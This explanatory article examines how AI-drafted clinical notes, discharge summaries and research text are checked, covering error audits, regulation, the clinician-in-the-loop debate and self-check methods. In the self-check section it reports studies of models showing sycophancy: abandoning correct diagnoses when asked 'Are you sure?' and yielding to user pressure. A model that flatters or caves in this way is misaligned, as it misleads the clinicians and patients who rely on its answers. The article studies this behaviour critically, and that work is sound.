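# Human verification of AI output in clinical and academic work

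## What gets checked, and by whom

Human verification of AI output means checking what an AI system has produced before relying on it. In medicine and research, the system is usually a large language model (LLM), which produces text by predicting it from patterns learned in training. An LLM's wrong sentences read as fluently as its right ones, so readers can't identify errors by style. Clinicians are responsible for the AI-drafted notes they sign, as researchers are for the AI-drafted paragraphs they publish. Both are usually advised to verify what they use, but Colson and Ballard (2026) point out in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* that such advice rarely describes how to do it.

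### What AI systems now draft

Physicians use AI mainly for summarising and documentation. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the physicians who answered the question used AI for at least one task in their practice. The most common task was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%). Physicians also used AI for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), visit notes and billing codes (28%), and chart summaries (28%). Fewer used it to draft replies to patients' online messages (19%) or to help with diagnosis (17%).

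The information an AI tool receives limits what it can get right. An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from a consultation, sometimes without access to the patient's earlier record, while a discharge-summary tool works from the record. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested a discharge-summary tool built into the electronic record of a Dutch academic hospital. It sends the model the patient's demographics, problem list, coded events and selected clinical notes in date order. Laboratory results, scans and vital signs reach the model only if someone wrote them into a note. In routine use, physicians must review and edit the draft. For the test, the team turned editing off, and clinicians rated 292 AI summaries alongside the physicians' own without knowing which was which. They rated the AI summaries about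 as correct as the physicians' but less complete.

Researchers use AI mostly for reading. Cursor's *Elsevier reports* describes a 2025 survey of 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier, in which 58% used AI, up from 34% a year before. Finding recent research was the most common use (61%), ahead of collecting and summarising literature (51%). Elsevier's own page on the survey, *How AI is transforming researchers daily work*, adds that 38% use AI to analyse research data and 38% use it to write or draft papers. The outputs that need checking are therefore summaries of papers, reference lists, and tables of data that a model has extracted from papers.

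### Kinds of error

Audits of AI scribes give a clear view of how a draft goes wrong, because a recording shows what the note should contain. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played eight acted consultations to seven commercial products and compared every note with a transcript. They sorted the errors into three kinds:

- A hallucination is content that nothing supports, such as "no chest pain" in the note when nobody had discussed chest pain.
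- A wrong detail contradicts the recording, such as symptoms lasting one week where the patient had said one year.
- An omission is information that should be in the note and is missing.

Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, wrong details 8.3% and hallucinations 7.8%. Four doctors rated severity from 1 to 5. About 18% of the hallucinations and wrong details scored 4 or more, compared with 5.3% of the omissions. Omissions still accounted for 60% of the severe errors because they were so much more common.

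A larger audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), found the same kinds of error. It put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, and 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes had at least one verified failure. Many of the failures concerned allergies and medication, where errors could do harm. Two of the three products also included a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations.

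Academic text can also contain citation errors, including fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in *The Lancet* of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. The auditors called a reference fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases, and they found 4,046. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated a far higher total of 146,932 in 2025 alone. That audit also covered three preprint servers, and the *Lancet* figure is a count of individual titles rather than an estimate.

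AI can also accurately cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support. In a milder version of this error, it cites the right paper but makes the findings look a little more consistent or conclusive than they are. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a chapter in a guide for researchers, calls this summary drift.

The hardest error to spot from the text alone is a true statement that does not fit the patient. For example, a drug may be the standard treatment for a condition but wrong for someone with failing kidneys. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviews a comparison of eight AI systems on four clinical pharmacy scenarios. In that comparison, 75% of the systems overlooked contraindications, the reasons a particular patient should not have a particular drug.

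Colson and Ballard use "hallucination" for nearly all of these errors, including outdated and misattributed content. The narrower sense, content with nothing behind it, is more useful for checking, because different errors need different evidence to expose them. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, make the distinction that matters most in practice, between content that the patient's data do not support and content that the data support but the output omits. A reviewer can test unsupported content if each sentence links to its source. To find missing content, the reviewer has to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was meant to save. All eight clinicians whom the lead author had interviewed raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had seriously considered omissions until the interviewer mentioned them.

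### The four checks

A self-check is a review of the output by the AI system that produced it. The system receives the draft, with or without its source material, and returns a list of doubts, a score or a corrected draft. The user can ask for the check in the same conversation or a new one. MIDAS favors a new one because the earlier answer does not anchor the model there.

A second-system check sends the draft to a different AI system. In clinical documentation this is usually an "LLM judge", a model that is given the consultation transcript and the note and flags problems. MIDAS groups this with checking in a fresh session of the same model, but a different model has at least some chance of not sharing the original's mistakes.

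A source check compares a claim with evidence the AI did not write, such as a patient record, a database or a published paper. The checker, which can be a person or a program, judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Colson and Ballard offer six ratings for this: directly supported, supported with qualification, extrapolatory, contradicted, not addressed, and source unavailable. An LLM judge that reads the transcript alongside the note performs both a second-system check and a source check.

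In human review, a person can accept, change or reject the draft and is responsible for the result. Their approval does not show how closely they read it. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) distinguishes a human *in* the loop, without whom the system cannot proceed, from a human *on* the loop, who monitors it and may step in. A person who signs a discharge summary is *in* the loop.

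### Measuring a check

A *claim* is one statement that a reader can judge true or false by itself. Suppose an AI-drafted report contains 200 claims, 20 of them wrong. A check that flags 15 of the 20 has a *catch rate* of 75%. If it also flags 9 of the 180 correct claims, its *false-flag rate* is 5%. The five errors that remain after someone corrects the 15 are *residual errors*.

On a cleaner draft, with only 2 wrong claims among the 200, the same check would raise about 11 flags on average, and one or two of them would point to actual errors.

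*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. For example, a pharmacist might miss 1 wrong dose in 10 when working alone but 4 in 10 when an AI system has proposed the doses.

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same items. Suppose checkers A and B each miss 20 of 100 wrong claims. If their misses are unrelated, B misses 20% of the 20 claims that A missed, so 4 escape both. If B misses half of them, 10 escape. If B misses all of them, 20 escape, the same number as if A had checked alone.

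All these figures depend on an answer key, and a good one is hard to make. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against the transcripts of the same consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The standard for calling something an error matters as much. In their scribe audit, Fox and colleagues gave one reviewing model the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions, and it upheld 9.3% under the strict one and 79.0% under the lenient one. A missing fact is not a claim in the draft, so before anyone can count omissions, someone has to write down what the draft should have contained.

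### A worked example

In an invented example, a 74-year-old man goes home after pneumonia with an AI-drafted discharge summary that has three errors. It lists the heart drug bisoprolol at 5 mg a day, but his medication chart has 2.5 mg. It records "chest clear on examination" for the day of discharge, though nobody examined his chest that day. It also omits his penicillin allergy, which a nurse recorded on the night he arrived.

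A researcher writing a review of home blood-pressure monitoring has an AI-drafted paragraph with two bad references. One cites a paper that does not exist. The other cites a real trial as evidence of a reduction in strokes, although the trial measured only blood pressure.

| Error | Self-check or second-system check | Source check | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Needs the medication chart | The chart contradicts the draft | Needs the chart, or a good memory |
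| Invented finding | Needs the clinical notes | The notes are silent | The doctor who saw the patient may know |
| Missing allergy | Needs the record and a list of facts to look for | Works only from the record to the draft | Needs someone to notice a gap |
| Fabricated reference | Guesswork without a database | A title search finds nothing | Looks genuine until someone searches |
| Misused reference | Needs the text of the paper | The paper reports another outcome | Needs someone who has read the paper |

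The two AI checks share a column because, in principle, the errors they can detect depend on the material they receive. Neither can find the wrong dose from the draft alone, since 5 mg is an ordinary dose of bisoprolol. A draft with 25 mg would look wrong to almost any checker. The two checks differ in how likely they are to repeat the original misreading.

It is hard to confirm from the source record that a finding was invented. If the record doesn't mention a chest examination, one may still have taken place, so the accurate result is "not addressed". The discharging doctor may have evidence that is not in any file.

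A reviewer who checks the draft sentence by sentence will find no error, because the draft omits the allergy altogether. If it had included the line "no known allergies", the reviewer could have compared that claim with the record. An AI check has a further weakness if the tool searches the record first and gives the model only extracts. If the search misses the nurse's entry, a second system working from the same extracts cannot detect the allergy either.

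Fabricated references are hard to detect by reading them. Those in the *Lancet* audit matched their papers' topics and carried the names of real researchers, according to The Decoder. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of AI answers to scholarly questions, one expert caught false citation details only because the mistake was in the expert's own name. A title search can expose a nonexistent paper in seconds, though Colson and Ballard caution that failure to find a source does not prove it was fabricated. A title search won't reveal that a real trial has been misused, which a checker can discover only by reading the trial.

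### Checking claim by claim

Colson and Ballard propose a five-step procedure for teaching medical students to verify AI output. Students check each claim separately because one paragraph can contain an accurate definition, outdated advice and a fabricated citation, and because confirming one statement tends to make nearby statements seem more credible than they should.

The student first splits the output into separate claims wherever one part of a sentence could be true and another false. Qualifiers such as dose, timing and patient group stay with their claim. In the paper's fictional example, an AI answer recommends "Drug X" for a patient with kidney impairment, and the student splits it into five claims: that a 2026 guideline recommends the drug, that it is the first choice for all adults with the condition, that it is safe in kidney impairment, that the dose needs no adjustment, and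 that this patient should start it today.

The student then decides what to check each claim against. Colson and Ballard name four targets: factuality, support in the cited source, recency and local validity, and applicability to the individual patient. The student checks the guideline claim against the issuing body's current publication and the kidney claims against a drug reference. These documents aren't enough to decide whether this patient should start today, which also requires consulting the supervisor and local policy and talking with the patient.

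The third step is to decide how much checking a claim needs. A claim needs more when it concerns a specific study or patient, when the information changes quickly, or when an error could do harm. A general explanation can be checked against a current textbook, but a high-burden claim needs authoritative evidence and review by a supervisor or specialist. The bisoprolol dose in the invented discharge summary is a high-burden claim.

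The reviewer then checks the evidence in the original passage, never in the model's paraphrase. Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence than it seems if both use the same data.

Finally, the student records the claim, the source and its date, the evidence inspected, any remaining doubt and a decision. The four possible decisions are to use the claim for orientation only, revise it, not rely on it, or escalate it to someone more senior or specialised. None of these covers a claim that passes the check, although the paper's sample record describes two claims as verified.

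Nobody has yet tested whether the procedure works better than telling students to verify. Colson and Ballard expect it to require more mental effort, especially from novices, and concede that the full version may be impractical in urgent care. For literature reviews, MIDAS recommends a less demanding approach of directly verifying the 20 to 30% of citations that the main argument depends on and spot-checking the rest. In a review with 50 references, that means directly verifying 10 to 15, which may or may not include the misused trial.

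The procedure also starts from the claims in the output, so none of its steps leads to the missing allergy. Finding it requires starting from the record and checking the draft against it. Fox and colleagues had AI systems list the facts a consultation established and then look for each one in the note. This found some of the omissions that an open question about missing content had not revealed.

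## Why a human check is required, and the case against relying on it

Most rules on AI in medicine and research make a person responsible for the result, regardless of earlier checks. People defend human review on three grounds: someone must answer for the result, AI output still contains errors, and the clinician or researcher involved knows things about the patient or study that are not in the records. These grounds call for different kinds of review, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

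### Three grounds for human review

The argument from accountability is that a signature identifies someone who can take responsibility for the output, even if the signer missed every error. If the 74-year-old man in the invented example takes penicillin because his discharge summary omitted his allergy, he or his family will want to know who is responsible and who will put it right. Nobody can sue an AI system or strike it off a medical register. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, applied similar reasoning to research in a position statement. COPE (2023) pointed out that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot take responsibility for a paper or declare a conflict of interest.

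The argument that somebody must answer for the output is hard to refute, but that somebody could be the hospital, the software company or the doctor who signed. Whoever it is does not have to read every line, just as company directors answer for accounts they did not add up themselves. Accountability prevents harm only insofar as the prospect of blame makes people more careful.

The argument from error is empirical. In the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, nearly a third of the AI-drafted notes had at least one verified failure, so the drafts need checking. It is less clear that a human reader is the right check, because readers miss errors and sometimes introduce them. Suppose a reviewer corrects half the wrong claims in a draft but spoils 1 in 100 of the correct ones. If 20 of 200 claims are wrong, the reviewer repairs 10 and spoils about 2, which leaves 12 errors instead of 20. If only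 2 are wrong, the reviewer repairs 1 and spoils about 2, which leaves 3 errors instead of 2. With these invented rates, review stops helping when fewer than about 4 of the 200 claims are wrong, so as drafts improve, reviewers have to spoil fewer correct claims for review to remain useful.

Some doctors and investors think AI will make human review counterproductive. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, 2026) cites studies in which AI systems alone outperformed people using the same systems on complex medical reasoning. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the investor Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that keeping humans in the loop may worsen clinical performance. But in a survey by the physician network Sermo,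 which EMARKETER also reports, 99% of respondents wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

The survey measured doctors' preferences, so it can't show whether their review improves decisions. The reasoning studies are more relevant, but they test one skill in isolation, as a licensing examination does, and the *BMJ Digital Health & AI* article acknowledges that they don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Comparing a discharge summary with a medication chart is a different task, and an AI system that reasons better than the doctor can still get the dose wrong if it isn't given the chart.

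The argument from local knowledge is strongest where the evidence exists only in someone's memory. The chest examination in the invented discharge summary is one example. Another is a researcher who remembers that a freezer failed halfway through an experiment, even if the data file doesn't mention it. But a doctor who signs a summary for a colleague's patient may know no more than the record contains, and most of the evidence for a literature review is in published papers, which anyone with access can read.

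Using AI may also reduce what the reviewer knows. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that people retain information better when they generate it themselves than when they read it. Clinicians who rely on AI scribes may therefore remember less about their patients than if they had written the notes. That would make them worse at spotting invented findings, the errors for which their memory matters most.

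### What the rules ask of clinicians

The EU's AI Act sets duties according to risk. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, an analysis for hospitals, conclude that most clinical AI tools count as high-risk, including those for diagnostic imaging, decision support and triage. Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of such systems. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

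- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

None of this requires a doctor to approve each output. Article 14 requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. In those cases, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

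The wording on automation bias is also modest. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but a person can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes how responsibility for reducing the bias is divided unequally between providers and the organisations that deploy their systems.

Dennstädt and colleagues explain that hospitals have their own duties under Article 26, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not mention time, although "support" could include it. In an EU study they cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations under the Act.

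Hospitals now have longer to prepare for the high-risk duties, because an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Dennstädt and colleagues suggest document indexing and translation as possible examples of lower-risk uses, so a tool that only drafts notes may be exempt from these duties, including Article 14.

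In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether a clinician can review its recommendations. By law, the software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must be intended to support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

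The FDA recommends that developers meet the review criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how they built and validated it. It also recommends showing relevant information about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. The patient's own data would be far more useful than the rest for catching the wrong bisoprolol dose in the invented summary, because a doctor could not learn from an account of the model's validation that this man's chart said 2.5 mg.

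The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the recommendation. It also holds that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a regulated device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. Even when the work is not an emergency, a doctor with thirty discharge summaries to sign before the end of a shift may have little time for each.

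The FDA lists discharge papers among its examples of software functions that can qualify as non-devices. A discharge-summary tool that meets all four criteria can therefore be used on a ward without FDA oversight as a device, partly because a clinician will be able to check its work. The law requires that the clinician be able to review the basis for the tool's output, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it.

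The World Health Organization (WHO) divides responsibility more widely. Its 2024 guidance on generative models, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, distinguishes the developers who build a general model, the providers who turn it into a product and the deployers, such as hospitals, who use it. WHO expects disagreement about where responsibility lies, but argues that each party is best placed to address some of the risks.

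### What the rules ask of researchers

Journals put the responsibility on authors. In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, humans are ultimately responsible for reviewing AI-assisted content and making sure it is accurate. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* adds that authors should disclose how they used AI, edit its output carefully and never cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Hiding the use of AI can count as misconduct.

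COPE likewise holds authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, including any part that an AI tool produced. An author who checked every reference but missed a fake one is as responsible for it as an author who checked none. COPE's later retraction guidelines also treat undisclosed AI involvement as misrepresentation that can justify retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

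People who write systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the evidence on a question, have more to do. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane and three other organisations that publish such reviews. Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They should critically examine existing evaluations of the tool, and may need to pilot it if they are unsure how it will perform on their topic. They should also report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, and describe how they verified the outputs.

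This kind of oversight starts before an author uses the tool for the review. Testing a data-extraction tool on 30 papers with known answers gives the author an estimate of its error rate, which they may never learn if they only read the finished table.

arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, has added a penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM had generated. Examples include hallucinated references, comments that the model left in the text, and placeholder data that nobody replaced with real results. In his post, which 404 Media quotes, Dietterich argued that such evidence makes it impossible to trust the rest of the submission. He made the announcement on X and not on a formal arXiv page,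 notes Tay, a data-services librarian at Singapore Management University, but he also described the policy in an interview with *Nature*.

arXiv's rules for authors returning after a ban appear to have become more flexible since then. According to Tay's account of the announcement, arXiv will take a paper from a previously banned author only after a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition applies in "a number of cases" and typically ends after three such papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. It would let a collaboration of thousands identify and discipline the member at fault, though arXiv might also suspend that person.

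Because its threshold is so high, the ban covers only the most visible failures. In the invented paragraph on home blood-pressure monitoring, the fabricated reference could get the researcher banned for a year. The real trial cited for the wrong outcome probably would not, because people also make that mistake without AI. Research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale. Sigurðsson also expects detection tools to become outdated quickly as AI systems change and authors adapt.

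### The objection to the clinician in the loop

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026) that requiring clinicians to approve AI outputs moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They attribute this approach to the FDA, the EU and WHO, although Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require approval of each output. In their view, the approach assumes that clinicians can look after patients while reliably detecting errors in complex systems whose workings they can't see, and patients should not depend on that as a failsafe.

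Their example is an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. The doctor has to choose without knowing which assessment is right.

| The doctor's choice | If the nodule is benign | If the nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's flag | The patient has unnecessary and possibly harmful care | The patient gets a timely diagnosis |
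| Override it | The patient avoids a biopsy, but the doctor must document and justify the decision | The patient comes to harm, and the doctor may be liable for the delay |

Doctors take a risk whether they follow the AI's flag or override it. If a needless biopsy injures the patient, the doctor who ordered it may have to answer for it, though the flag would help explain the decision. Overriding the flag creates extra work even when the doctor is right, and a missed cancer could lead to a lawsuit. A doctor who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to follow the tool, even after spotting what is probably an error.

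The case is therefore better evidence about liability than about detection. The endocrinologist easily notices the possible error but has difficulty acting on it. The tool's developer is also regulated, at least in the United States, where software that analyses ultrasound images is a medical device. The shift of responsibility is clearer for generative AI in primary care, which Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe as often general-purpose and unregulated. It is clearer still under the FDA's four criteria, where developers face fewer requirements partly because the doctor can review a recommendation.

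The liability problem is also smaller for most drafted text than for a thyroid scan. A doctor who changes bisoprolol from 5 mg to 2.5 mg in a draft can point to the medication chart. The problem returns when an AI draft recommends a treatment or a test, because the record may not show whether the advice is right.

AHRQ gives several reasons to expect clinicians to miss AI errors, though only experiments can show how often they catch them. People monitor automated systems poorly, especially systems that are usually right. They may also examine an output less closely when it agrees with what they already suspected. Hospitals often introduce AI to reduce mental effort, and clinicians may save that effort by checking less carefully. A *Lancet* Viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, as summarized in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional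 constraints often reduce review to a cursory approval.

If these critics are right, the argument from error is much weaker. The argument from accountability still holds, but it becomes less fair to the doctor, who has to answer for mistakes that the working conditions made hard to find.

### Sharing the responsibility

One response is to keep clinicians responsible for what they can control and give developers and hospitals enforceable duties. A commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen proposes four conditions for meaningful oversight, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. Clinicians need to know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice. The conditions would apply from procurement to decommissioning.

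Hospitals control much of this. They decide how many summaries a doctor must sign in an afternoon, and they can refuse to buy a tool that does not link each sentence to its source. Developers control other parts, and Flemyng and colleagues call on them to publish how their tools work, how they tested them and where the tools perform badly. Without that information, a reviewer has little basis for deciding which outputs to distrust.

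An injured patient also needs compensation. WHO suggests that governments could presume that the AI system caused the harm, so the patient would not have to prove it. They could also impose strict liability, under which the patient would not have to show that anyone was at fault, though WHO warns that this may discourage the use of more sophisticated systems. Another option is a no-fault compensation fund, which could pay the man with the penicillin allergy before anyone had decided whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company was to blame.

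Fewer than 10% of the countries that answered a WHO/Europe survey had liability standards for AI in health, UN News (2025) reports, while nearly all saw clear liability rules for manufacturers, deployers and users as a way to encourage adoption. Fifty of the 53 countries in WHO's European region, which extends beyond the EU, answered the survey (WHO/Europe, *Is your doctor's AI safe?*, 2025).

Another response is to keep human review but stop treating it as the only safeguard. For systematic reviews, Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study when only one person screens the abstracts, as is common in rapid reviews. They suggest that AI could act as a second reviewer, which would help catch the person's mistakes.

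Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Innovation and Control* that human oversight in clinical care should be proportionate to the harm an AI output could do. They consider it neither practical nor necessary for a person to oversee every output, and would concentrate oversight on high-stakes uses such as diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. They suggest enforcing this through medical-device regulation, which would not cover drafting tools that do not count as devices.

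A discharge summary is hard to place on such a scale. Most of its sentences are harmless, but one wrong dose can put a patient back in hospital. Sorting the sentences by risk would lead the doctor to the bisoprolol dose. It would not lead her to the missing allergy, and neither would any other check that starts from the draft.

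## Asking the same system to check its own output

A doctor about to sign an AI-drafted discharge summary could ask the system that wrote it to check it. This takes seconds and needs no second product. The check can be a three-word question or a procedure with several steps, and its design affects whether it removes errors or adds them.

### "Are you sure?"

The simplest self-check is to ask the model "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. The model receives the original task, its first answer and the question, then either repeats or changes its answer. The question contains no new facts, so any correction has to come from something the model could have used the first time.

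In 2023, *Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments* asked the models whether they were sure of their answer after each of 80 multiple-choice items in the style of the US medical licensing examination, because a changed answer might reveal uncertainty about the first one.

A change may also make the answer worse. Samsel and colleagues (2026), in *Too agreeable to be accurate?*, tested ten LLMs on short written cases. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) reports that after "Are you sure?", the models changed more correct diagnoses to wrong ones than wrong diagnoses to correct ones, so overall accuracy fell. Its summary of the study doesn't include the size of the fall or the names of the models.

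In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, the same question made little difference to the scores of four models on 376 exam questions:

| Model | Answers changed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22 (5.9%) | 2 fewer correct |
| DeepSeek | 15 (4.0%) | 1 more correct |
| Grok | 30 (8.0%) | 2 fewer correct |
| Qwen | 25 (6.6%) | 1 fewer correct |

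At most 10 of ChatGPT's 22 changes can have been corrections, because the changes that spoiled a correct answer outnumbered them by two.

Asking an accurate model to check its own answers can lower its accuracy even when it is more likely to change a wrong answer than a correct one, because it has more correct answers to change. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly and, when asked to check them, changes 10% of its correct diagnoses and 30% of its wrong ones. It loses 8 correct diagnoses. It also changes 6 wrong ones, and if half of the replacements are right, it gains 3. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

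Models also tend to go along with what a user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy, and "Are you sure?" can read as a hint that the answer is wrong. In the simulated emergency-care encounters of *SycoEval-EM* (2026), every persuasion tactic succeeded between 30% and 36% of the time, which suggests that the pressure mattered more than the argument. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in medical conversations with increasingly forceful objections, and Google's Gemini models gave way least. A model can also give different answers to the same question without any influence from the user, so *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) adjusts for this instability when it measures sycophancy.

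### Critique, then rewrite

A more structured self-check separates finding faults from fixing them. The model first receives the draft, preferably with its source material, and lists what is wrong. It then receives the list and writes a corrected draft.

The system may miss errors or flag correct sentences in its critique, and it may change passages it hadn't criticized when it rewrites the draft. A user who reads only the new version won't see those changes, so it's safer to compare the two drafts.

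Unnecessary criticism can be a bigger problem than false reassurance. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had models review excerpts from research methods. The models almost never approved flawed methods to please the user, but they often recommended revising sound ones. How often depended on the vendor and on whether the model was used through the consumer product or the programming interface. The models were not reviewing their own writing, so this is only indirect evidence about self-checks. Still, a researcher who accepts every suggested revision could end up with a worse methods section.

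Some results are favourable. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* reports that prompting models to evaluate and improve their own answers produced better health information, although the study developed only one detailed scenario, about acne treatment. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review, reports that OpenAI's o1 effectively corrected its own answers to questions about pneumonia guidelines. o1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

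### Verification questions

Another method is chain-of-verification, in which the model writes a question for each claim in its draft, such as "What dose of bisoprolol does the medication chart show?" It then answers the questions without the draft in view, using the source material, or from memory if there is none. Finally, it compares the answers with the draft and lists the mismatches.

Hiding the draft matters because a model that has "5 mg" in its input may repeat it. But the answers still come from the same model. When asked who wrote the nonexistent paper in the invented blood-pressure paragraph, the model may produce the same fictitious names. If it produces different names, the mismatch reveals a problem but doesn't show whether either version is true. The questions also wouldn't cover the penicillin allergy, because the draft never mentions it.

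### Sampling several answers

In sampling, a program gives the model the same task several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and measures how well the results agree on each claim. Disagreement is a warning, so if four of five drafts give the bisoprolol dose as 2.5 mg and one gives 5 mg, someone should check the chart. For questions with short answers, the program can also take the most common answer.

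Comparing several drafts from the same system can reveal errors that appear in only some of them. If the same wrong dose would appear in 3 of every 10 drafts, five independent drafts would differ on the dose 83% of the time. If it would appear in 9 of every 10, they would differ only 41% of the time. If the model misreads the chart in the same way every time, all five drafts will give the same wrong dose.

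Unlike verification questions, sampling can reveal an omission. If two of five sampled discharge summaries mention the penicillin allergy, comparing them shows that the other three left it out. Comparing long documents is harder because two drafts can state the same fact in different words. A program usually needs an LLM to decide whether they agree, and that LLM can also make mistakes.

### Asking for the supporting text

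Researchers who use AI to extract data from a paper can give the model a list of items and ask for a value and an exact supporting quotation for each. An ordinary text search can then confirm that each quotation appears in the paper.

A quotation can be accurate and still not support the value the model entered. Suppose a trial randomised 412 patients and analysed 389. The model could enter 412 as the number analysed and accurately quote the sentence about randomisation. Someone has to read that sentence to notice the mistake, although this is much quicker than searching the whole paper. The method doesn't work when the model enters "not reported", because no quotation can show that the information is missing from the paper.

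### Errors in the model's own text

All these methods work better if a model can recognise mistakes in its own writing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model then answered. In Tsui's simplest example, the model corrected "1 + 1 = 3" in the user's message but not in its own reply.

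The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 multi-step maths problems with errors that another model inserted, and 448 problems with genuine errors from LLM solutions. Tsui calculated each model's blind spot from how often it reached the right answer in the two versions:

*Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)*

For example, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was in the user's message, but only 42.7% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427 ÷ 0.997, or about 57%. A blind spot of zero would mean the position of the error made no difference. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training.

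Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would lower it from 64.5% to about 7%. "Wait" doesn't identify the error, but it works because an LLM continues a text in ways its training makes likely, and the word often comes before a correction. In all five datasets Tsui examined for training ordinary models to answer questions, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait", compared with medians of 30 and 170 in two collections of text from reasoning models. Tsui also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,306 reasoning examples, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%.

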